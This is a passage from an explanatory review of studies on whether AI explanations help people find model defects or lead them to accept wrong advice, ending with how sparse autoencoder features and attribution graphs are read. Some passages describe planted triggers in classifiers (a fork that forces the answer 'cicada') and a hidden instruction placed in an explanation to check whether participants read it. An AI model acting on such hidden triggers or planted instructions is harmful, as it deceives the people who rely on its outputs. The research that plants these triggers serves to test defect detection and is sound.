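A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that predicts the answer but has no meaningful connection with what the model is supposed to judge. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created one in X-rays of children's hands, which a model had to sort into five stages of bone development. They added a hospital's tag, "MGH", to the X-rays from the pre-puberty stage. The model could then classify those X-rays correctly by detecting the tag, but if it did, it would misjudge an older child whose X-ray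 carried the tag.

To confirm that a model had learned this shortcut, the researchers took untagged X-rays that the model had placed in other stages, added the tag, and counted how often the answer changed to pre-puberty:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x \text{ with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \mid f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big]$$

They called a model defective if the score was above 0.85, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class they tested. They also made models that relied on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and repeated the work with knee X-rays and dog images.

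The researchers then compared heat maps using the same similarity index as in 2020. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays. Guided Backprop, in the last column, is a related method that passes only positive influences back through the network.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
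|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known signal | Defective model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Defective and sound models, both on untagged X-rays | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Defective and sound models, both on tagged X-rays | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | Sound model on tagged X-rays, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

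A high score is good only in the top row, where it means the maps highlight the tag that the model uses. The cause-for-concern measure simulates a tester who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without it. If the two models' maps look alike, the tester gets no warning. In the last two rows, a high score means the sound model's maps also highlight the tag, although that model ignores it.

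The maps showed the tag when the researchers tested them on tagged X-rays. They did not show the blur even on blurred X-rays, with detection scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across all three tasks. The false alarms are just as troubling, because a tester who saw colour on the tag could not tell from that alone whether the model was using it.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but by their own scale three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar, so something had changed. Nobody can say whether a score of 0.37 should worry a tester without knowing how similar the maps from two sound models would be. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, show how uninformative the measure can be. An ideal heat map they invented, which always revealed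 the fault when it could, scored 0.991, and one made of pure noise scored 0.996.

Cardozo and colleagues propose training a second model to tell from an explanation whether it came from a defective model. When given heat maps for pictures of simple 3D shapes, this detector was right at least 98% of the time, even on pictures that lacked the planted signal and belonged to unrelated classes. People could see nothing wrong in those maps, so heat maps can carry information about a defect that a human reader misses. But the detector was trained on 70 defective and 70 sound models, all labeled, for each kind of signal, and a tester looking for an unknown defect has no such examples.

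### What users did with and without a warning

In another experiment in the 2022 paper, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation. These were SmoothGrad; concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user picks; and a ranking of the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

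| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Defective model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective for people who had not been told about the signals, because none led them to reject the defective model. That is a fair standard for a release decision, where an undecided tester may let the model through. Even so, among people who had not been told, the defective model's median rating was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one, and the paper reports all three differences as statistically significant. With ranked training pictures, the sound model's rating was lower too, which suggests general doubt. With heat maps and concept scores, only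 the defective model's median fell. The explanations therefore gave partial protection, and nothing here suggests that they made people worse at spotting the defect.

The warning helped only people who had concept scores, the one group that rejected the defective model. Heat-map users gave the same median ratings with and without the warning. Among people with no explanation, those who were warned gave the sound model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who were not, but did not rate the defective model any lower. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so a small shift in opinion can move a median by a whole point.

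The paper calls its participants practitioners, but only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. Its results are better evidence about people with mixed technical backgrounds than about professional auditors.

### Why naming the defect makes the task easier

A tester who suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag can collect X-rays that carry the tag, ask for heat maps for the pre-puberty class, and check whether they highlight the tag. A tester with no specific suspicion has to choose the images and the class blindly, then recognise the fault among everything else the maps highlight. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) formalises this difference by treating an audit as picking one bias from the set of all biases that the training data might contain, a choice that reduces to yes or no when the tester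 already suspects a particular bias.

Choosing which images to examine may be the hardest part. If one X-ray in 100 carries the tag, a tester who looks at 20 random ones has an 82% chance of seeing no tag, and then even a perfect heat map could not reveal the problem. The students who recognised that a wolf classifier relied on snow had not been warned about the snow, but the researchers had chosen the photographs for them.

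Researchers sometimes overlook the difference between finding a defect they planted and finding an unknown one. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The researchers inferred that the explanations would also expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. But such a developer wouldn't know which recordings contained coughs or what a cough would mean, as the researchers did.

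Defects are easier to identify when users can choose from a short list of candidates, but users still often fail. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada". They tested tools that generate pictures of whatever provokes a given answer, so the user needs no example of the trigger. A thousand people tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people using any single tool succeeded no more than 50% of the time. Casper and colleagues also say that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs.

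Software can do part of the search by flagging cases where the model's explanation is unusual. But *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual reasoning may be rare but clinically valid, so a specialist still has to decide whether each flagged case is a defect.

### Whether a tool that only confirms suspicions is enough

Defenders of explanation tools can reply that testers usually have some idea of what to look for. Hospital tags are a familiar problem, and Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A team could keep a list of such shortcuts and use explanations to check a new model for each. In support of this approach, concept scores worked for people who had been told what to look for, and the researchers give instructions for such checks.

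The case is weaker for heat maps, because they can also raise false alarms when a tester is confirming a suspected defect. A tester who already suspects that the model relies on the tag is likely to take colour on it as proof. Heat maps can also give false reassurance, because they mark a region without showing what in it mattered. *Mask of truth* (2024) notes the same limit for eye photographs.

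A tester who suspects that a model relies on a particular signal can often check this more directly than by using an explanation. The researchers determined which of their models relied on the tag by adding it to X-rays and seeing whether the answers changed. Explanations are more useful when nobody can cleanly add or remove the suspected signal, as with the type of scanner. But such a signal may be spread across the whole image, like the blurred background, which was the one signal that heat maps and concept scores both missed even when the researchers tested for it.

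### Later searches for unnamed faults

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used software to group together pictures on which a model often fails, and asked 15 people to describe in words where the model did badly. They then tested each description on new pictures. People were right more often with these groups than with a random selection of the model's mistakes. But different people often drew different conclusions from the same group, and a description that fitted more of the pictures in its group was not more likely to be correct. The software sorts errors and does not explain predictions, so the study tests an alternative to heat maps more than heat maps themselves.

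Studies from 2025 and 2026 address the question less directly. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners used two tools to search for groups of errors. All four preferred the new tool, but the researchers did not score whether the practitioners were right. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked which of a model's concepts were spurious, so they were told what kind of fault to look for.

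Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested without human readers whether a heat map's concentration on the chest could help identify a model's wrong answers. They used 303,768 decisions for each of two models. Adding the concentration measure to the model's own confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011, on a scale where chance and perfect detection are 0.5 apart. For one model, it made detection worse at the Vietnamese hospitals because the link between concentrated maps and correct answers had reversed. A radiologist might see more in a map than this measure captures, and the study looked at single errors, not a defect in the whole model.

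These studies neither confirm nor overturn the 2022 comparison between people who knew about the signal and people who did not. Some evidence does suggest that explanations help people find flaws. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Olson and others with an AI that played the video game Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw altered game scenes that would have changed the AI's move. Rachum and colleagues plan a benchmark in which an AI coding agent tries to repair faulty models with different explanation tools, or with none, and is scored on how well the repaired models perform.

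## Lay participants who followed wrong advice

A tester has to judge a whole model, but most users only decide whether to take an AI's advice on a single case. Researchers can recruit hundreds of people online to make such decisions, far more than the specialists in the hospital and factory experiments. Much of the evidence that explanations make people accept wrong output comes from these large samples. They can also help separate two effects that are combined in an average. Explanations might make people accept more advice of every kind, as in the example of 100 cases, or they might make people less likely to reject wrong advice in particular.

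### Product reviews and law-school questions

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies did better alone than people did with its help. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with help from an AI that scored 87.0% by itself. With an AI that good, people can become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often.

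Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant either judged whether 50 reviews, all of beer or all of books, were positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a guide to the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each kind of review and 65% of the questions. In pilot tests, unaided people scored 87% on beer, 85% on books and 67% on the questions. The researchers paid a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

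One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the questions. Some explanations supported only the recommended answer, and others also supported the AI's second choice.

The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their accuracy further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% unaided, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

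This average combined two opposite changes on the beer reviews and the law-school questions. Explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people accept more advice, whether or not it was correct. The AI was right on 42 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so a gain of one percentage point on the 42 would cancel a loss of about five on the eight. The researchers report no significance test for this split, and the results for wrong advice come from only eight reviews and seven questions.

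Book reviews showed the opposite pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the explanation were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants saw the right answer after each review, so they may have learned to distrust the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the questions.

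Bansal and colleagues also tried showing reasons for the AI's second-choice answer only when its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not clearly improve. On beer reviews, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence items, so doubting it more often could lead people to reject right answers as well as avoid mistakes. People still liked this version when a researcher had chosen the highlights by hand. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

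### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a glass-box model. In four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first three, the researchers randomly varied whether people could see the model's formula and whether the model used two features or eight. They chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched, with one exception. The two-feature model was

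$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

This formula prices a 726-square-foot apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. The researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment of the same size with three bathrooms, which the formula prices at about $1.5 million. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, far more than they would plausibly be worth in such a small apartment. Anyone who could see the formula had the information to work out why the price was too high.

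In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, so they understood it fairly well. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw either formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw neither.

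| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw the formula correct the large error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | Two-feature model only, no guessing of its predictions | Yes |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual apartments | No clear difference |

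The effect was real but small. The published test statistics imply that in the first experiment, people who saw a formula stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's price, or roughly 2% of $1.5 million. In the second, the gap was about $7,000 on a price of about $150,000, or between 4% and 5%. Neither experiment found a clear difference on a less unusual one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment.

This is good evidence that seeing a model's workings made people worse at correcting a large mistake, because the comparison groups got the same predictions without the formula. In an unplanned analysis, people who saw the eight-feature formula followed the model slightly less closely than everyone else on ordinary apartments, so a general rise in acceptance of its predictions cannot explain the result. The harm was specific to unusual cases that the model got badly wrong.

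People who had no model gave lower estimates for both unusual apartments in the first experiment. The inflated predictions therefore misled people even when the formula was hidden, and seeing the formula made their estimates for the three-bathroom apartment worse.

The last two experiments suggest ways to prevent the added harm. The gap did not appear when people made their own estimates first. It also disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment when a message pointed out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. For an even more unusual apartment of 350 square feet, a gap remained after the warning, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that software could flag unusual cases automatically, but in their experiment they knew which apartments were unusual because they had invented them.

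The formula did not reliably make people more confident in the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who used the eight-feature model without a formula. There was no significant difference in the second experiment.

### Loan decisions with a dashboard or a chatbot

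*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) is a clear recent case of people following more wrong advice when they had explanation tools. The 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, while the others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, through a dashboard or a chatbot. The table leaves out a second scripted chatbot, which gave similar results.

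| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

Each figure is an average of individual participants' rates, so the second and third rows do not combine exactly into the first.

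Explanations made people switch to the AI's answer more often, most clearly when the AI was wrong. Every group with explanations kept right answers significantly less often than the group that saw only advice. Only the group with the scripted chatbot took up right advice significantly more often. The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations made people worse at resisting wrong advice, but not that they made people less accurate overall, since final accuracy did not differ significantly.

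Each person received wrong advice on only about three applications, and not everyone had started with the right answer on those. The 11% for the GPT-4 chatbot is also less reliable than the other figures because He and colleagues added that group later, outside their registered plan.

People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent 62 minutes on the study on average, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only advice, so rushing does not explain why people followed wrong advice. Yet the features that chatbot users named as most important to their decisions matched the model's most important features less well than those named by dashboard users.

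### Used cars and advice that seems to agree

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Written explanations did not clearly change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% without them, 37.7% with them), but they significantly raised acceptance of correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%.

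A small increase in acceptance of all advice would fit both of these results, so they do not show that explanations affected only right advice. A direct test found no sign that the effect of explanations on acceptance depended on whether the AI was right. The estimate for wrong advice is also less precise, because participants saw three times as many right recommendations as wrong ones. Its 95% interval runs from about eight points less overriding to about four points more.

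Explanations made people slightly more accurate, probably because they agreed more often with an AI that was better at the task than they were. People who saw only the overall recommendation were right 61.8% of the time, and would have been right more often if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

The same experiment tested another way of showing how the AI reached its answer. Some people saw two extra verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. These verdicts raised the rate at which people accepted right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were significant, so this display did make people more likely to accept the AI's advice in general, including when it was wrong.

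The change came from cars on which the two verdicts agreed. On those cars, the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, people overrode wrong advice about as often as those who had not seen the separate verdicts. Agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that its accuracy was 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. The verdicts also came from the same language model, so they were not fully independent.

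### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

People may not need an explanation if they can check the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's stated certainty and two documents that participants could open. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw no real explanation, another saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's level of certainty.

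| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts, and there was no sign that its effect depended on whether the verdict was right. The experiment therefore found no evidence that either type led people to follow wrong advice or protected them from it. People accepted slightly more verdicts, both right and wrong, when they saw reasons for the verdict, and slightly fewer when they saw reasons for the certainty, but these differences were not significant.

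People who saw explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence lets people assess AI output more critically. That may be why explanations did no measurable harm here, but the experiment cannot test this idea because every group had access to the evidence.

People who reported more trust in the AI said they used its explanations more often (r = 0.26) and the evidence less often (r = −0.29). Both correlations are weak, accounting for about 7% and 8% of the variation, and they do not show that explanations create trust or that evidence reduces it. Distrust may instead lead people to check, as it did for one participant who said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

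This experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* and is the source of the 0.425 correlation between trust and following advice. However, Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within all three groups. Average trust did not differ detectably between the groups, and use of the verdicts differed only slightly, so the positive and negative correlations can hardly both be right.

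### Text, bar charts and experience with AI

The format of an explanation may affect people differently depending on how familiar they are with AI. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed responses from 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out. The AI was right about 73% of the time, and its explanations showed each feature's importance as highlights, a bar chart or text. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

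Text explanations were the most misleading format for people without AI experience. With text, they switched to wrong advice 73.3% of the time and to right advice 76.7% of the time, so they followed advice at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong. Bar charts were the most misleading format for people with AI experience, who switched to wrong advice 59.0% of the time and to right advice 53.0% of the time, compared with 36.9% and 51.1% with text.

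Spillner and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance. They describe the split between right and wrong advice but did not test whether it varied by format and experience. They found that text increased switching less among people with AI experience than among people with less, but that test combined right and wrong advice.

Differences between two rounds of testing also weaken the comparison with no explanation. The researchers tested highlights and no explanation in the first round, using advice they had set by hand, and text and bar charts in the second, using advice from a trained model. People switched more often with text and bar charts, but the different rounds and advice could account for some of the increase.

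Many participants barely read the explanations. In the second round, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. The AI's answer in that case matched everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI's answer matched their own as when it did not.

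## How researchers read sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs

Someone who judges loan applications or used-car prices can check an AI's explanation against what they know about loans or cars. Researchers who study the inside of a language model have less to check against, because nobody knows in advance what the model's internal numbers represent. They use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break these numbers into features, label each feature in ordinary words, and draw attribution graphs of how the features affect one another. Anyone who relies on a label assumes that the feature is a real part of the model's workings and that the label describes it well. Researchers have tested both assumptions much more than they have tested the people who read the labels.

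### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. A single number in the list rarely has one clear meaning, since it may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. Many researchers think this happens because the model represents more concepts than the list has numbers. On this view, each concept has its own direction, a pattern across the whole list, and the patterns rarely get confused because only a few concepts are present at once.

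An SAE is a small neural network that tries to find these directions. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a model that sorts news articles by topic and represents each token by 768 numbers. Their SAE works in three steps:

1. It computes a score for each of 6,144 features from the 768 numbers.
2. It keeps the eight largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
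3. It multiplies the direction of each remaining feature by that feature's score and adds the results, which should come close to the original 768 numbers.

If $x$ is the activation, $z$ the list of scores and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, then

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ sets most scores to zero and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. In the standard version, training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

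$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the scores to penalize every feature the SAE uses, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of scores, like the one for news articles, doesn't need the second term.

Neither term measures whether a feature matches a concept. Developers hope that an SAE can rebuild activations from a few features only by finding the ones the model uses, but the penalty on scores can work against this. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S. Suppose that the activation for "short" combines a "starts with S" direction at strength 3 with a direction for the word's own meaning at strength 4, and that the two are at right angles. Using two features gives a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, while a single feature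 in the combined direction rebuilds the activation equally well with a penalty of only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that also carries the "starts with S" part, and the general feature stays off for that word, an effect called feature absorption.

### From examples to a label

An SAE's features are identified only by number. To name one, a reader looks at passages where it was active and works out what they have in common. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *DECODE* how an interpretability researcher read feature 13143, one of 16,384 features from an SAE for Gemma-2-9b, an open language model from Google.

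The interface showed passages and highlighted the words on which the feature was active, including "station", "static" and "Stanford". Someone had already chosen which texts to search and which passages to display. Many tools show only the passages where a feature was most active, but this one also included passages where it was less active.

The researcher then had to decide which shared property of the highlighted words mattered. The words had little in common except their first three letters, so "words starting with sta" was a natural label. If the words had been "station" and "stadium", a label such as "public places" would have fitted equally well.

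A label also implies that the pattern holds in text the reader hasn't seen. Here the obvious generalization was wrong, because the feature appeared to cover every word starting with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. The researcher found the exception by comparing the two features, neither of which looked wrong on its own.

Finally, a reader may assume that the model uses the feature for whatever the label describes. The passages show when the feature is active but not how it affects the model's output. To find that out, researchers have to change the feature's activity and see how the output changes.

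SAEs can have thousands or millions of features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They then test each label by giving it to a language model, which must use it to distinguish passages where the feature was active from random passages, or correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. A high score means the label helps predict where the feature is active. But random passages are an easy test. If a feature is active on words starting with "sta" except "state", the label "words starting with sta" would probably still pass, since few random passages contain "state".

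In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model passages in which a feature was active, asked it to write similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on those too. For a feature that responds to "watermelon", the new passages might include a sorbet recipe and a watermelon-eating competition. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer.

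The new passages don't seem to explain the failures. People who did not know where each passage came from judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature, and 83% of those that activated it, to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. But Tian and colleagues excluded about four fifths of the features they sampled, mainly rare ones and ones that did not respond to shortened passages, so the share of unreliable features could be different among those excluded.

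These gaps matter most when a reader draws conclusions from a feature being inactive. A feature labeled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests, so its inactivity does not show that a request is harmless.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers knew before SAEs became popular that the examples activating a neuron most strongly could mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google.

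Neuron 221 seemed to have a different, easily interpreted meaning in each of three text collections. Its top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who had used only one of these collections could have settled on a clear label with no sign that anything was wrong.

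To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, and in only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept in the network.

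Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the extreme sentences differ between collections.

The result applies directly to neurons in BERT, not to SAE features, which researchers designed to have clearer meanings than neurons. Using varied text also reduces the risk of the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels are less prone to it because its examples come from a broad mixture of sources and because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word. But it concedes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest examples all came from one kind of text.

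### Good scores without much learning

Before training, a language model's weights are random. If the features of an untrained model are as easy to label as those of a trained one, a convincing label doesn't show that the model learned the concept. Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps in a similar way, by randomising networks.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to versions with random weights, then used a language model to label 100 features from each SAE and test the labels. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance for a control in which the same word received new random numbers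 each time it appeared, so the test did not give everything a high score.

An untrained model can score well because it still represents each word consistently. A sparse autoencoder can find a "watermelon" feature in it, and the label will correctly describe when that feature is active, even though the model has learned nothing about watermelons.

Heap and colleagues did find that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. They also accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect learning. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and of models trained on chess also found clear differences. The results are therefore a reason to distrust average label scores, and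 to distrust labels for single words more than labels for ideas that people can express in many ways.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and handicapped the SAE. One version had to use random feature directions. Another had random weights in the part that decides when each feature is active. A third could adjust its directions, but only within a limited distance of a random starting point. These baselines scored nearly as well as normal SAEs on standard tests:

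| Test | Normal SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (how well labels predict activity) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing (whether single features match known concepts) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (whether changing features allows precise edits) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Every baseline still learned something, so these figures don't show that a normal SAE's features are random. In the version with adjustable directions, each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. Two random directions in a space this size are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so such a turn could bring a feature from about 90 to about 53 degrees away from the direction of a real concept. Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that passing these tests is not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. Another limitation is that the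 interpretability scores come from a single training run.

They tested the same question more directly with artificial activations made from 3,200 features they had chosen. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Yet three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of feature scores for each token, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, it found almost all of them. TopK may be better at finding real features, but using it doesn't make label scores trustworthy, since Heap and colleagues also used TopK SAEs.

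### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is meant to show how multiple features together produce an output, while a label describes a single feature. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in two 2025 papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

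The researchers first train a replacement model. It replaces the layers of the original model that process each token separately with up to 30 million features similar to those of an SAE. In a test on a smaller model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original got right but with less than 80% confidence.

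To study one prompt, researchers calculate the differences between the replacement model's internal numbers and the original model's, then add them back as error terms. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly. As in the bail study, matching outputs don't show that the replacement reaches the answer in the same way.

The method also copies the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, and holds it fixed. A graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why the model moved it there.

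Next, software calculates how strongly each feature affects later ones. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$. The total input to $t$ is the sum of its incoming links. With invented numbers, a "Texas" feature might receive 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 0.5 from an error term, for a total of 4.5. No one can interpret the error term, so a ninth of this feature's input remains unexplained.

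An attribution graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of links. The software removes the features and links that matter least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still include hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links.

Researchers then do the last step by hand, reading the examples for each important feature, labeling it, and combining related features into groups called supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, the finished diagram shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by whatever shared property mattered for the claim they wanted to make, and found no automatic method that could do this for all their cases. They did not measure whether the groups were coherent and left readers to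 judge.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The way they change the features guarantees some of the internal effects that a graph predicts, so they rely most on changes in the model's answer.

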